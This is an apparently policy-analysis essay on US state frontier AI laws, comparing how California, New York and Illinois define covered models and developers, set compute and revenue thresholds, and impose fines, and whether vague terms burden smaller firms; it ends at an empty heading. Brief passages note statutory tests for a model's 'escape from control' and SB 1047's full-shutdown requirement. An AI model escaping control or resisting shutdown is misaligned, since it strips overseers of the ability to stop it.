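# Unclear definitions and the burden of penalties on smaller firms in US state frontier AI bills

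## The state bills and the two objections

State frontier AI bills are proposed or enacted laws that regulate developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. These laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents to the state. The state attorney general can sue developers that fail to do so. Technology companies and trade groups have fought such bills on many grounds, including two objections to how they are drafted. They say that key terms are too unclear to comply with and that the fines threaten smaller firms more than large ones.

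Both complaints came up in a public exchange in June 2025, just after New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a list of concerns about the bill. He said it was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions", which made it hard to know how to comply. He thought the definition of a "safety incident", which developers must report, could combine with the 72-hour reporting deadline to produce many needless reports and distract companies from the real problems. He was unsure whether a company would be allowed to correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action. He also warned that "multi-million dollar fines could be imposed for minor, technical violations", which he saw as a real risk to smaller companies.

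Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, replied that a fair amount of this was misleading. RAISE applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing power for the final training runs of frontier models, a group he described as very small and highly resourced. He wrote that lobbyists were painting the bill as a burden on startups and that Clark's language helped them do it. He added that courts typically keep the maximum fine for severe violations, that the 72-hour deadline matched the one for cyber incidents in financial services, and that the first report could be short. Bores thought that a right to cure, a period in which a firm may correct a violation before the state can penalise it, would leave enforcement by the attorney general "effectively toothless".

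Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology industry, shared Clark's worry about small firms. It complained on June 18 that several bills from that session, including RAISE, would impose heavy compliance burdens and put firms at risk, "especially startups and smaller companies". Six days earlier, Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE in the other chamber, had described it in a New York State Senate (2025) press release as a requirement on "the largest companies". The two sides disagreed about which firms the bill covered, even though its text was public.

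### How a frontier AI bill is built

The bills differ considerably in wording, but each has a coverage test, a set of duties, a list of events to report, and enforcement by the attorney general.

The coverage test starts from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers that make up the model, called weights, to improve its outputs, and a developer can count the operations this takes. The statutory threshold is usually 10^26 operations, and a model above it is a frontier model. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days of continuous running to reach that threshold.

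Legislators use compute to identify models and add a financial test to identify companies. New York's 2025 bill used a developer's spending on training compute. The laws now enacted in all three states use revenue instead. A company that has trained a frontier model, or in California has begun to train one, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year is a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties.

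The three enacted laws apply only to foundation models, which are general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that are trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. A model built only to read X-rays would not qualify. One common way to adapt a foundation model is fine-tuning, a further and usually much shorter round of training on narrower material, such as legal documents or examples of good answers. Companies often fine-tune a model that somebody else trained, so the drafters of a compute test must decide whose operations count toward the threshold.

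The central duty is to keep a safety protocol, a written plan for testing a model and limiting the harm it could do. The June 2025 text of RAISE, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, attaches several duties to the protocol. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to put a protocol into effect, publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the state, and keep the full version for as long as the model was in use plus five years. It also had to review the protocol every year and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or enormous damage.

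California's legislature left out that last prohibition. Under the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has fewer duties. It must publish a short report when it releases a model, report serious incidents and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. One of the legislature's stated reasons was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

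In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends this reliance on disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a reasonable argument for leaving some flexibility in the laws' wording, but that flexibility also leads to complaints about unclear terms.

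Reporting works like the incident rules in other hazardous industries. Each statute lists the incidents a developer must report, such as certain thefts of a model's weights, and sets a deadline that runs from when the developer learns of one. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, but 24 hours in all three states when lives are in immediate danger.

If a developer breaks one of these duties, the attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty, which is a non-criminal fine meant to punish the developer, not to compensate a victim. A developer could therefore owe a penalty for a missing document or a late report even if its model had hurt no one. The statute sets a maximum, and the actual sum depends on the case. The maximum is tens of millions of dollars for repeat violations in New York's 2025 bill, and a few million in the current New York and Illinois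 laws.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

Four bills make up most of the story so far.

| Bill | Main dates | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024; passed the legislature the same year | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
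| Illinois SB 315 | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties starting a year later |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the four. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), it would have made developers liable for critical harms that their models caused or materially enabled, required them to build in a way to shut the models down fully, and obliged cloud computing companies to monitor what their customers were training. Each of those provisions drew opposition. Open-source developers, for instance, worried about the shutdown rule because it is hard to see how a company could switch off copies of a model that other people are running. After the veto, Phillips-Robins and Singer write, legislators in several states turned from liability toward transparency. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047,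 made the same shift with SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the less strict successor to the vetoed bill.

New York's RAISE Act changed after it was signed, so readers have to check which version a source describes. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated a "chapter amendment", a follow-up act that revises a law soon after signature. The amendment, described in the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), aligned several key definitions with California's, introduced the revenue threshold, kept the 72-hour deadline, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to issue regulations. Clark and Bores argued over the 2025 version, which is no longer the law but still turns up in descriptions of it. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares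 the Illinois act with a New York statute whose criteria include $100 million of compute costs and a 100-person threshold for harm, both of which come from the 2025 version.

Illinois mostly followed the same pattern. As Levi and colleagues explain, it is also the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audit requirement and the duty to publish a safety framework both begin in 2028.

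California legislators introduced two further bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on December 7, 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). AB 1 would bring in state-assigned evaluators and let California's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training or release. SB 27 would let the same office limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research. A duty to publish a safety plan looks mild by comparison, so exactly what the bills' terms cover will matter more.

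Congress could preempt state frontier AI laws, meaning override them with federal law, but it has not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists three attempts at preemption from the past year, and none is a statute. They are an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on AI developers, although one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to survive.

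### Two complaints and the link between them

Clark had written that Anthropic would keep working on state bills as long as nothing existed at the federal level, and that such bills should focus narrowly on transparency, so his thread was not opposition to state regulation as such. The company later backed SB 53 and other state bills. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates" and for exempting startups and smaller companies.

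Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later cited both SB 53 and RAISE as examples of laws that spare smaller companies, according to a commentary in Lawfare. This seems to conflict with Clark's warning about RAISE, unless Amodei meant the revised version. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 lists two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. It lists three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as opposed unless the bill was amended.

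The complaint about clarity is that developers cannot work out in advance what the law requires of them. An unclear definition of a safety incident is a problem for a company with 50,000 employees as well as one with 50, although the larger company can afford more lawyers. A legislature could fix this by rewriting the definitions without changing the fines, but that may not be easy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign approaches, observes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

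The objection that fines are disproportionate would hold even if every definition were clear. A maximum fine set at the same dollar amount for every firm takes a larger share of a small firm's money than of a large one's. A flat cap is also open to the opposite criticism. In a reply to Frazier, a critic of RAISE, LawAI reports Frazier's objection that the penalties might be too small for large companies as well as too large for small ones. Changing the penalty would fix this without any change to the definitions. Anthropic has since proposed a policy framework in which fines depend on a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

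The two objections are distinct, but each makes the other more serious. Suppose a developer discovers that a stranger has been using its model through a stolen account. Under the 2025 text of RAISE, unauthorized use was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. If this episode qualifies, the developer must tell the state within 72 hours, and failing to do so is a violation. If it does not qualify, the developer does not have to report it. A firm that cannot tell which is true also cannot tell whether it risks no fine or a fine of several million dollars, so it cannot sensibly decide how much to spend on avoiding one. The size of the fine also makes the unclear definitions matter more, because few companies would worry about a vague term if the worst outcome were a letter asking them to file a form.

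This is why the right to cure came up in the exchange. It lets a company that misreads a vague duty correct the mistake without being penalized. Bores worried that a company that understood the duty could use the same right to ignore the law until someone noticed.

His remark about the $100 million line, however, addresses only the complaint about fines. It doesn't clarify what counts as an incident for developers above that line. Even on fines, it holds only if the definitions of "frontier model" and "large developer" really do keep small firms out, and if any company able to spend $100 million on compute can also bear the fines. The second condition is not obviously true, since a young company can spend its investors' money on training long before it has much revenue.

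## Who is covered: the definitions of model and developer

Whether a state frontier AI bill covers small firms depends on how it defines a model and a developer. SB 1047 set thresholds for compute and training cost. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also counted a developer's total spending on frontier models. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted use compute and then revenue. On the most natural reading, none of them covers an ordinary start-up that builds on somebody else's model. They differ most in how they treat a company that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue.

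### From training cost to revenue

The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024. The version sent to the governor covered a model if the developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at the average price of renting cloud computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no test for company size, presumably because its drafters thought that anyone able to pay $100 million for a training run was large enough.

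The bill required the original developer to guard against the risks of modified copies, which it called "covered model derivatives". But a copy fine-tuned with 3×10^25 operations or fewer counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A covered model retrained for $50,000 to ignore its safeguards would therefore have been neither a covered model nor, under that clause, a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, because other clauses required the original developer to assess the risks of such modifications. The gap would not have hurt small firms, though, because anyone who spent so little on fine-tuning did not count as a developer anyway.

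RAISE kept both conditions for a model, added a clause on distilled models, and defined a separate class of "large developer". New York legislators reprint a bill under a new letter each time they amend it, and the prints of RAISE differ. In the A print, published by the New York State Senate, a large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent a total of over $100 million on training frontier models. The legislature passed the B print, which kept the $100 million total. A full-size frontier model had to cost more than $100 million, so anyone who had trained one met these spending tests. The tests could exclude only companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

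SB 53 began with no financial test. Its text of July 8, 2025 covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, Wiener agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in annual gross revenue to avoid burdening smaller startups. The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. A later analysis by the committee shows that the figure was $500 million by September. The same round of amendments that raised it also created the lower tier. A company below the threshold would have had no duties under the July amendments, but it has lighter duties under the final law.

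New York adopted the $500 million threshold in its 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same two figures in Illinois. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists only two differences in scope between those laws: New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities doing academic research.

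| Text | Which models | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and over $100 million at cloud prices; or a fine-tune of such a model using at least 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million | "Developer": whoever performs the "initial training", or a fine-tune above those lines |
| RAISE, A print (2025) | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in "compute cost"; or any model made by "knowledge distillation" from one | "Large developer": has trained a frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million "in aggregate" on frontier models |
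| RAISE, B print (passed June 2025) | As in the A print, but a distilled model counts only if its own compute cost exceeds $5 million | "Large developer": over $100 million in total on frontier models |
| California SB 53 (in force) | A "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | "Frontier developer": has trained or begun to train one. "Large frontier developer": over $500 million in gross revenue, with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year |
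| New York RAISE, as amended in 2026 | As in California, with a link to New York | As in California, except universities doing academic research |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same two tiers and the same $500 million |

A separate bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "or" at a compute cost above $100 million. SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE bill used "and", so a model had to meet both thresholds, but under the Illinois bill it needs to meet only one. Some firms might welcome this wider definition, because the bill would also shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and met the other conditions.

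### Which operations count

The 10^26 threshold is a rule in the legal sense, because the legislature fixed its content in advance, but developers still have to decide what to count toward it. The definitions refer to operations used to train a model and make no distinction by precision, so a calculation on four-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, although it takes far fewer computing resources. They also leave unclear whether to count smaller experiments before the main training run, runs abandoned halfway, and the use of existing models to write training material for new ones. One developer might count all of this toward the model it releases, and another might count none of it. The choice makes no difference for a model at 5×10^26 operations, which is already over the threshold, but it could determine whether the law applies to one at 9×10^25.

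The enacted laws also require that a model be a "foundation model", which they define with terms such as "broad data set" and "distinctive tasks" that are vaguer than a compute threshold. A chatbot plainly qualifies, but a model trained on protein sequences from every known species might not, depending on whether a court considers its data broad and its tasks distinctive. This ambiguity affects few companies today, because nearly everyone who uses 10^26 operations is building a general-purpose system.

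Later modification is a more practical problem. California's law counts toward the total the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This is clear enough for a company that keeps improving its own model. If it spends 8×10^25 operations on the original run and 3×10^25 on later rounds, the total is 1.1×10^26, which puts the model over the threshold even though no single run exceeds it.

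Coverage is less clear for a company that modifies somebody else's model. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay from the bill's last weeks in the legislature, says that a company which fine-tunes another's model has no obligations. A reader replied by quoting the counting sentence and asking why the fine-tuner's total should not include the original run. That is a fair question if the sentence is read alone, but the definition of a frontier developer points the other way. It refers to the computing power "the person" has used or intends to use, and the fine-tuner did not use the computing power of the original run. It would also be odd for a law whose stated aims include sparing small companies to make thousands of them frontier developers through a sentence about counting. The essay's reading is very probably right, but a start-up's lawyer has to combine two definitions to reach it.

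The essay raises a related problem for the original developer. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the provision does not say who must have modified it. If a stranger downloads an open model and alters it heavily, the original developer may not know, and could hardly describe the result. The essay proposes adding a sentence to exclude changes by unaffiliated third parties. A court might well exclude them anyway, since the duty arises when the developer itself deploys a model.

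It is also somewhat unclear when coverage starts. California's definition includes a company that has begun a training run and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that plans a run of 2×10^26 operations but stops at 6×10^25 would be a frontier developer when the run begins and perhaps not when it ends. This ambiguity matters less because most of the duties begin when the developer releases the model.

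### How to price the computing power

The cost tests in SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE bill created an uncertainty that the enacted laws avoid. Both bills priced the computing used in training at average cloud rates when training began, "as reasonably assessed" by the developer, and RAISE specified published US prices. Actual spending did not count, so a company that owned its chips would have had to estimate the cost of renting them.

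In the earlier example, ten thousand chips reached 10^26 operations in about 116 days, or 27.8 million chip-hours. That would cost $100 million at $3.60 per chip-hour but $56 million at $2, so at the lower rate a developer could use almost 1.8×10^26 operations before reaching the $100 million threshold. Cloud companies charge different rates for different chips and discount long contracts, so a developer could defend a range of figures. The words "reasonably assessed" gave a developer some protection if it chose a low figure in good faith.

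Falling prices would also have shrunk coverage over time. A model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations costs $150 million at the higher price and $83 million at the lower one. Both bills would have covered it only at the higher price, even though its capabilities are the same at either. This would have helped small companies, but a legislator worried about dangerous models would see a loophole that grew as hardware improved.

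### Affiliates and buyers

Basing the threshold on revenue removed the pricing question but raised the question of how to treat corporate groups. In California and New York, the $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and MeriTalk reports the same for Illinois. Without such a rule, a large company could stay under the threshold by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a different bill, defines an affiliate in the usual way, as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

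Control is clear when a parent owns all the shares, but it is harder to judge in arrangements common among AI companies, where a cloud provider may own 30 or 40 percent of a laboratory, supply all its computers and hold a seat on its board. If that amounts to control, the provider's revenue counts and the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer from the next calendar year, regardless of its own sales. Gross revenue can also be unclear, because a developer that sells access through a reseller could count the customer's full payment or only the share it receives. Accounting rules address this, and the question matters only to companies with revenue fairly close to $500 million.

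In 2025, RAISE had no revenue threshold, so affiliates mattered less for coverage. Its definition of a "person" included a group of persons acting in concert, which would have made it hard to avoid coverage by splitting a training budget among several shell companies. The A print also allowed a court to hold affiliates jointly liable if they had structured themselves purposely and unreasonably to avoid liability.

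Buying a frontier model was the one clear way for a small firm to come fully under the A print. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model, the buyer became the large developer and took on its duties, but if the seller kept any rights, it remained responsible. No spending test applied to the buyer, so a 20-person company that bought a frontier model cheaply from a failed laboratory would have faced the same maximum fines as the largest developers, up to $10 million for a first violation. That result is defensible, since somebody has to answer for the model and the seller may no longer exist. Still, it is an exception to the claim that RAISE applied only to companies spending over $100 million, and the bill's defenders did not mention it in the June exchange.

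The California and New York laws define a frontier developer by whether it trains a frontier model. Under that wording, a company that buys a model but trains nothing is not a frontier developer, even if it runs the model for millions of users. If it buys the whole company that trained the model, that company remains the same legal person and is still a frontier developer, but its new owner's revenue is now counted together with its own.

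### A cheap distilled model under RAISE

Distillation is a way of making a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one. A developer collects a large model's outputs on many tasks and trains the small model to reproduce them. The A print treated any model produced by distilling a full-size frontier model as a frontier model, with no minimum cost. This alarmed some readers because distillation can cost very little.

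Suppose a company with 12 employees spends $50,000 distilling an open frontier model into one that runs on a laptop. Under the A print, the company would first have to decide whether this was "knowledge distillation", which required the small model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the large one. That phrase is vague, and a laptop model might not meet the requirement. On the cautious assumption that it does, the company has produced a frontier model.

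The company is still not a large developer, because it has trained no frontier model costing more than $5 million and has spent $50,000 in total on frontier models, against a requirement of over $100 million. The A print required only large developers to write a safety protocol, publish it and report incidents, so this company had none of those duties. Someone who read only the A print's definition of a frontier model could easily have concluded that it did. Under the B print, a distilled model had to cost more than $5 million to count as a frontier model, so the laptop model did not count and the company had none of those duties under that version either.

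A company with a much larger budget could also fall outside the A print's definition of a large developer. For example, a hedge fund might spend $120 million training specialised models, none above 10^26 operations, and then distil an open frontier model for $300. The $120 million would not count, because the fund did not spend it on frontier models.

The $5 million floor did change the result for companies that were already covered, or that distilled on a large scale:

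- A large developer that distilled its main model into a phone-sized version for $1 million needed a safety protocol for the small version before releasing it under the A print, but not under the B print.
- A company that made 100 distilled models at $1 million each and one at $6 million had spent $106 million on frontier models under the A print, which made it a large developer. Under the B print only the $6 million model counted.

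It was also unclear which costs counted toward the floor. "Compute cost" meant the cost of compute "used in training a model", which might or might not include running the large model to produce the training examples. That step can take as much computing power as training the small model. A developer that spent $4 million on the examples and $3 million on the training would have been over the floor if both counted and under it if only the training did.

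New York's 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause, and this problem with it. According to Morrison Foerster, the amended definition covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and distillation is no longer a criterion. The new definition is simpler but covers fewer small, efficient models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, had welcomed the clause as a sign that regulators were catching up with new training methods, and they note that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, contains the same criteria.

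### Three firms

Three invented companies illustrate the effect of these definitions. The first is a technology giant that trains its own models. The second is a laboratory with hardly any customers and $2 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. The third is a start-up that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on legal documents. The costs below assume a price of $3.60 per chip-hour.

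| | Giant | Laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $80 billion | $40 million | $3 million |
| Operations it performed | 5×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 | 4×10^22, on an open model trained with 5×10^26 |
| Cost of those operations | $500 million | $150 million | $40,000 |
| SB 1047 | Developer | Developer | Not a developer |
| RAISE, both 2025 prints | Large developer | Large developer | Not a large developer |
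| The three enacted laws | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered, on the likelier reading |

The large company has full duties everywhere, and no plausible reading of any clause would exempt it. The start-up has performed only 1/2,500 of the required number of operations. Even if a court counted the original training run towards the start-up's total, its revenue would keep it in the lower tier.

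Only the laboratory's position changes much. Under SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE bill, it had the same duties as the giant, with 1/2,000 of the revenue. It would have had no duties if cloud prices had been $2 an hour when it began training. The enacted laws give it the lighter duties regardless of the price of computing. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2028.

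So Clark's worry about smaller companies had some basis in the 2025 text, if "smaller" meant a company like this laboratory. Tech:NYC's complaint about startups in general did not fit RAISE. Gluck's chart is an example of how easily the word causes confusion. According to the chart, neither enacted law is scoped to small developers, but "even smaller firms" that meet the definition of a frontier developer must publish reports. Both statements are true if "small developers" are companies that train no model using close to 10^26 operations, and "smaller firms" are companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

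### How many models and firms qualify

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That claim cannot be right, because outside estimates already had xAI's Grok 3 above the threshold in June 2025. It also conflicts with the article's own count, since the law would cover no companies if none had trained or begun training such a model. The estimate of five to eight is still plausible because it fits the list of companies known to train at this scale.

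Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from July 2026, counts a handful of models above the threshold. It cites projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies will grow more slowly, since one company can release several models a year. By Crowell & Moring's reading, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, so the companies need not be American.

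The projections matter for small firms because the compute threshold is a fixed number of operations, and the price of an operation keeps falling. If the work that now takes a chip-hour cost a tenth of the $3.60 figure, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $10 million, which many venture-backed companies could afford. The compute test would then no longer keep small firms out. The revenue threshold only determines which tier a firm falls into, so those below it would still have the lighter duties.

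### Whether compute and revenue measure the right things

Newsom gave the best-known objection to compute thresholds in his veto of SB 1047. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn support this objection on technical grounds, since compute is only one input to a model and better data or training methods can replace much of it. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. A compute threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. They also suggest that developers may stop training just below the threshold and so release worse models.

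That last suggestion is implausible for most companies. A laboratory with modest revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, which is little reason to abandon a better product. The point about missed models is much stronger, because distillation alone makes it likely that some models below the threshold will match older ones above it.

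Defenders of the threshold mostly concede this and argue that the alternatives are worse. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto concluded, in a passage quoted in the Assembly committee's July analysis, that training compute works best as an "initial filter" for choosing which developers to scrutinize more closely. It thought compute might still be the most attractive cost-based measure, because data set size and spending are hard to compare across developers. A developer can also estimate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn themselves accept the need for a bright line, because a test with several qualitative factors would leave companies too uncertain.

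Other governments have tried to correct for the weaknesses of a single compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, but it lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk and lets the European Commission add models that fall below the threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A similar provision would address part of Newsom's concern about specialised models. The state laws have none, and their definition of a foundation model may exclude specialised models altogether.

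Addressing this criticism would worsen both problems the industry complains about. A law that covered every dangerous model regardless of compute would reach more small firms, and a test based on danger would be harder to apply in advance than a count of operations. The compute threshold is a rough guide to risk, but it is one of the clearer parts of these laws.

Revenue draws the opposite criticism, that it has nothing to do with risk. *More on SB 53* points out that a model above 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean start-up trained it, so a legislature worried about what models can do has no reason to consider the developer's sales. The essay also objects that the test counts revenue from the whole company. It cites a figure of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, any of which would face the heavier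 duties if it built its own frontier model. Those 9,100 are all the companies that meet the revenue half of the test, whether or not they build a frontier model, and the essay itself expects almost all of them to license one from someone else.

Revenue is better defended as a measure of a developer's resources than as a measure of danger. The committee's September analysis describes the tiers as a way of putting stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping a baseline for everyone above the compute threshold. Revenue is a convenient but slightly crude measure of resources. A wholesaler with $600 million in sales and a two percent margin earns $12 million a year, yet it counts as a larger company than the hypothetical laboratory with $2 billion in the bank. A test that included funds raised from investors would rank the two more sensibly, but it would also put the heavier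 duties back on some of the young companies that the revenue threshold was supposed to protect.

In its findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". *More on SB 53* advises companies that rely on the exemption to plan for it to narrow or disappear.

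## What a developer must do: the definition of a safety protocol

Clark's complaint about unclear definitions applies to some parts of the safety and security protocol in New York's 2025 bill much more than others. The definition of a protocol mixes items that are easy to check with items on which careful engineers might disagree. The bill also added two duties about the model itself, which are even vaguer.

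### The five parts of New York's definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, requires a protocol to do five things, several of which refer to "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

| The protocol must | What an outsider can check | What calls for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Describe protections and procedures against critical harm | Whether the document describes any | Whether they are "reasonable" and would "appropriately reduce the risk" |
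| (b) Describe cybersecurity protections for models within the developer's control | Whether it covers administrative, technical and physical protections | Whether they are "reasonable" and appropriately reduce the risk of break-ins and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors" |
| (c) Describe the testing procedure "in detail" | Whether it deals with six listed possibilities, such as misuse, modification and escape from control | How much detail is enough, and what risk is "unreasonable" |
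| (d) Enable the developer "or third party" to comply with the act | Very little | What the requirement means |
| (e) Designate senior personnel responsible for compliance | Whether it names someone | Whether that person is senior enough |

The duty to name a responsible person is the easiest to meet and to check. The testing requirement is also fairly concrete, because a regulator can read the protocol and see whether it addresses, say, the chance that someone will run the model on far more computers than the developer planned.

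The first two parts are harder. Suppose a developer writes in its protocol that it will train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and ban users who keep asking. The protocol plainly describes some protections, but whether they are reasonable depends on what else the developer could have done, such as removing certain chemistry papers from the training data. The bill gives no method for comparing these options. Both parts include the words "if successfully implemented", which narrow the question a little. A court would judge the protocol on the assumption that it works, so a later failure would not by itself make it deficient.

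Part (d) makes more sense beside the earlier A print of the New York State Senate bill, which required a protocol to state its requirements in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The third party was presumably the independent auditor whom developers would have had to hire each year. The B print dropped the auditor and the requirement for detail. Its words "or third party" look like a leftover, since the act gives third parties nothing to comply with. These cuts spared developers some work but also removed the part of the definition that would have made them write checkable commitments.

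The revision helped newcomers more. Under the A print, a company about to train its first qualifying model needed a shorter protocol before it began. The B print placed no requirements on such a company until it was ready to deploy the model.

The bill is more specific about "appropriate redactions" than about "appropriate safeguards". It lists five grounds on which a developer could redact the published copy, including trade secrets and employee privacy, but has no similar list for safeguards.

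### Appropriate safeguards and the ban on release

A developer can meet most of the requirements for a protocol by writing a good document. Two further provisions of the RAISE Act concerned the model itself. Before deploying it, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also could not deploy the model if that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* describes RAISE as "centrally a transparency bill". That is a fair description of most of the text, but it leaves out the limits these two provisions put on deployment.

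The safeguard requirement and the deployment ban overlap heavily. The ban matters only when no available safeguard can reduce the risk to a reasonable level, and the developer then has to withhold the model. "Deploy" included the company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer that thought a model too dangerous to sell could not use it to write the company's software either.

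Neither provision defines how much risk is unreasonable. In negligence cases, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would avoid. If a safeguard that costs $5 million a year lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, it avoids $10 million in expected harm each year, and a reasonable developer would pay for it. If it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point, it avoids $1 million, and a reasonable developer might not. Insurers can estimate the chance of a warehouse fire about that precisely from past fires, but nobody has comparable records for AI disasters, and two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

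SB 1047 used much the same vocabulary but tied it to the developer's conduct. Its central duty required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, where a court compares what the defendant did with what a sensible person would have done in the same position. A developer that tests thoroughly but misses a danger nobody could have found has taken reasonable care. RAISE's ban, read literally, depended only on whether the release created an unreasonable risk.

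Gluck, whose chart notes that SB 1047 originally contained the same ban, labels the New York version "Strict Liability", the legal term for liability without fault. The label is only partly accurate. The ban does not mention what the developer knew, while the bill's rule against false statements covers only those made "knowingly". But strict liability usually means that a developer is liable for a disaster however careful it was. Under the ban, the state would still have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, and a court could probably judge that only by what a developer could have known at the time. The ban was severe in another respect, since the state could sue over a risk before any harm had occurred.

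### Vague standards and open models

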